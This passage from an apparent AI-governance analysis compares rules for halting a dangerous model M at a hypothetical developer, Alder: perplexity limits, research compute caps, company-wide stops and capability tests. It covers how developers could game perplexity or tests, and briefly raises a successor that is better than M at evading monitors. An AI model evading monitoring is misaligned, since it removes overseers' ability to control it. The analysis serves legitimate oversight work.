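M may also be larger than a real triggering model would be. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, often far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). If efficiency improves 4.5 times a year, repeating a 10²⁶ FLOP model after six months would take under 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The disclosure also weakens California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a safety net, since models this capable could fall below it.

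The repeat would not take long either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If M took four months to train, Alder could match it half a year later with less than two months of training on the same chips. A halt based on weight ancestry alone would therefore delay Alder by a few months and cost it a lot of money, but would not keep it from having a model as dangerous as M.

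### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits that do not depend on a model's ancestry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues for comparing developers' base models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

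Perplexity comes from the same logarithm that served as the loss in distillation. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and a model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) / 4 ≈ 0.80.

The perplexity is e raised to that power, about 2.2, so the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. If a better model gave the last token a probability of 0.625, its log-perplexity would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

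OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

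Suppose that M's base model scores 0.76 and officials set Alder's limit at the same figure. Alder could pretrain the successor until it also scored 0.76, stop there, and repeat M's reinforcement learning, which would produce a second M without breaking the limit. To prevent a restart, officials have to set the limit at a score where the successor's base model is still clearly weaker than M's, such as 0.80.

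For pretraining, such a limit is more practical than a capability floor. Engineers can measure perplexity on any checkpoint without tools, human testers or a dangerous experiment, and they can also predict it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Officials could therefore ask Alder for a forecast before the successor's run begins, and refuse permission if the forecast was below 0.80.

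However, the measure does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to 凤凰网科技, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years in ways that did not lower perplexity.

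Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall. If this result applied to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would apply, especially once a limit had pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training.

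We can use the same figure to estimate how long a limit would hold Alder back. Suppose the weaker base model at 0.80 leaves the finished successor 5 points below M on that index. At 6.9 points a year, better post-training would close the gap in about nine months. A perplexity limit also wouldn't stop Alder from giving M itself more reinforcement learning, because that doesn't involve pretraining a new base. The limit could supplement a halt on M's weights but not replace one.

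### Gaming the measure and saving up advances

The AI Futures Project supports Pachocki's limit but doubts that it would hold for long. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, and by this measure it looks worse than GPT-3.5.

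An auditor would notice that trick at once, but others are subtler. Alder could train on an objective other than predicting the next token, or add data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo. It could also change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the values of −ln p for a test text add up to 800. If the model splits the text into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 800 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00, although the model predicts the text just as well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this problem. To catch the other tricks, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and datasets, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, because a developer can have good reasons to change its training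 objective.

Their other main objection is that unused advances build up. A perplexity limit stops Alder from training a better base model but not from learning how to train one. Its researchers could keep testing ideas on small models, and Alder could apply them all at once when the limit ended. After one year of 4.5-fold progress, a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would achieve what would have taken 2.25×10²⁷ FLOP with M's methods. Someone could also steal the ideas in the meantime. A halt on M's weights has the same problem, which is why a repeat of M needs less compute every month.

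Something like this may already have happened at OpenAI. gw attributes the company's sudden improvement in 2026 to two years of research that it applied all at once after fixing its pretraining problems. gw isn't certain of this, but considers it the best explanation so far.

Larsen and colleagues would also prefer to limit research into better pretraining. Barnett and colleagues list a ban on such research among the tools for a worldwide halt, and rate it as needing significant effort before anyone could use it. They see no technical obstacle to writing a ban on algorithm research into the rules that AI models follow. Such a rule would slow Alder's researchers if they rely on models for much of their work, though they could still do the research themselves.

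### A cap on computation for research

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting how much of a company's computation goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that uses 64% of its computation for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities. On a slower course, the company would use about 20% for capabilities research, 51% for serving customers and 11% for the other research. They estimate a year's delay under a stricter cap of 15% on capabilities research, starting in January 2027.

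Training a more capable model counts as capabilities research whatever weights it starts from, so the cap applies to a restart. Suppose Alder's chips can perform 5×10²⁴ FLOP a day. With 64% of that for capabilities work, Alder has 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP a day and could finish the 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP repeat of M in 75 days. With 15%, it has 7.5×10²³ FLOP a day and would need 320 days, even if it stopped all its other capabilities research. At that rate, the 6×10²⁶ FLOP successor would take more than two years.

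The cap slows a restart without forbidding it. Because the limit is a share, it also loosens as the company grows. If Alder doubled its number of chips, the 320 days would become 160. A fixed limit on computation would avoid this, but officials would have to lower it regularly as training became more efficient.

A cap doesn't hinder harmless projects much. Alder could still train its small model for sorting support tickets, although it would have to split the 15% between that model and others. Dean and Larsen don't think the exact boundary of capabilities research matters much, as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from computation it has put in another category. A cap also doesn't require anyone to determine whether a run is related to M.

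A cap depends on how a company divides its computation between capabilities and safety, so auditors would need access to that figure. Companies have so far been reluctant to give such access. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess this division when METR studied its research in the autumn of 2026.

### Regulating the company

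In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that AI law should apply to large developers and not to particular models, which would leave models out of the definition altogether. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

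Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns a model very like the M-designed one. In their example, a regulated model discovers a powerful new architecture, and its developer uses it to train a model too small to be regulated in its own right. They ask whether the new model should count as regulated because of where its design came from, whether the answer changes if people also contributed a great deal, and what happens when the new model discovers the next architecture. A law could answer these questions, but they doubt that it could do so clearly enough while methods are changing so fast. A law that applies to the company does not have to answer them.

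They also point to dangers that don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. Requiring the developer to protect its methods would prevent this kind of restart by somebody else, but a halt that covers only M and its relatives would not.

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed design in which a model's properties trigger rules that apply to the whole company. They are discussing who should be regulated and don't propose a halt, but the design would suit one. In the Alder example, M would trigger the rules and Alder would have to stop all general-purpose training, so it could not start training the successor. Officials would not have to compare weights, trace datasets or work out how much of a design came from M.

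A company-wide stop would also halt harmless work. Suppose Alder has 40 training runs in progress or planned, and four of them would produce a model as dangerous as M. A company-wide stop would stop all four, so its recall is 100%, but the other 36 runs it stops are harmless, so its precision is only 10%. Alder would also have to stop work on its other models, which a narrow halt would let it continue.

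A company-wide stop also gives Alder a stronger reason not to look for danger in its models, since one bad result could halt all its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this incentive by basing the trigger for the rules on spending. That works for reporting duties but not for a halt, which has to begin with evidence of danger. The alternative is to have outside evaluators run the decisive tests on a schedule that Alder can't change.

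### Comparing every new model with M

A narrower rule would cover any new Alder model that tests at or above M's level in the dangerous area, whatever its origin. If M's hacking skill triggered the halt, Alder could continue training a successor without hacking tasks as long as its hacking scores stayed low, even if Alder had reused M's data and code. This is the fairest of the rules because it stops models based on what they can do.

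Like a capability floor, it acts late. If the successor reaches M's level four-fifths of the way through its training, Alder will already have used 4.8×10²⁶ FLOP, and the dangerous weights will exist. Anyone who steals them can continue training them. The order would have to freeze the unfinished successor and its checkpoints just as it froze M, so even a rule that ignores ancestry would soon require tracking a second family of weights.

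Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends. Test scores also vary by chance. Suppose the rule covers any model that solves at least 70 of 100 hacking tasks. A model that would solve 75% of such tasks in the long run still has about a one in ten chance of scoring below 70 and escaping the rule. If Alder could run three such tests with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 27%. The order should therefore count every test and set the threshold well below M's own score.

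An order that tested only the skill that triggered the halt could allow a successor that was worse than M at hacking but better at evading monitors. Kaplan would track a finished model's pretraining loss, its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period.

The table applies each rule to Alder alone and assumes that Alder trains the student. The perplexity limit is 0.80, and the last row covers the small model for sorting support tickets.

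| Model | Perplexity limit | 15% research cap | Company-wide stop | No model as capable as M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | stops more pretraining, not reinforcement learning | slows it | stops it | stops it once it tests near M |
| Sibling | misses it | slows it | stops it | stops it if it tests near M |
| Continued model | stops it | slows it | stops it | stops it |
| Licensed copy | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
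| Student | misses it unless its own base passes 0.80 | slows it | stops it | stops it if it tests near M |
| Successor | stops it during pretraining | slows it | stops it before it starts | stops it late in training |
| M-designed model | stops it if its base passes 0.80 | slows it | stops it before it starts | stops it once it tests near M |
| Ex-staff model | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
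| Ticket sorter | allows it | allows it within the cap | stops it | allows it |

### Where ancestry still matters

Only the company-wide stop blocks the successor's training run without requiring anyone to predict its result. Under that stop, M's lineage no longer matters inside Alder, but it matters as much as before outside the company, because the stop doesn't cover the licensed copy or the ex-staff model. Officials would still need to know who outside Alder holds M's weights, and whether a new company is continuing M's development with Alder's people and code. The spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest would not help much with a new company unless that company already planned to spend $1 billion in its first year.

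Officials would also have to consider ancestry if they wanted to exempt harmless work. The obvious exemption is for small runs, say those below 10²⁴ FLOP, which would let Alder finish its ticket sorter. But 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning on M could make M considerably more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that training a model to reason often adds more capability per unit of computation than other kinds of post-training. The exemption would have to exclude any run that starts from M's weights or the base model's, and any run that trains on M's answers in the dangerous area. Alder would then have to declare the starting checkpoint and data sources of every small run it wanted to exempt, and an inspector would have to check them against Alder's logs.
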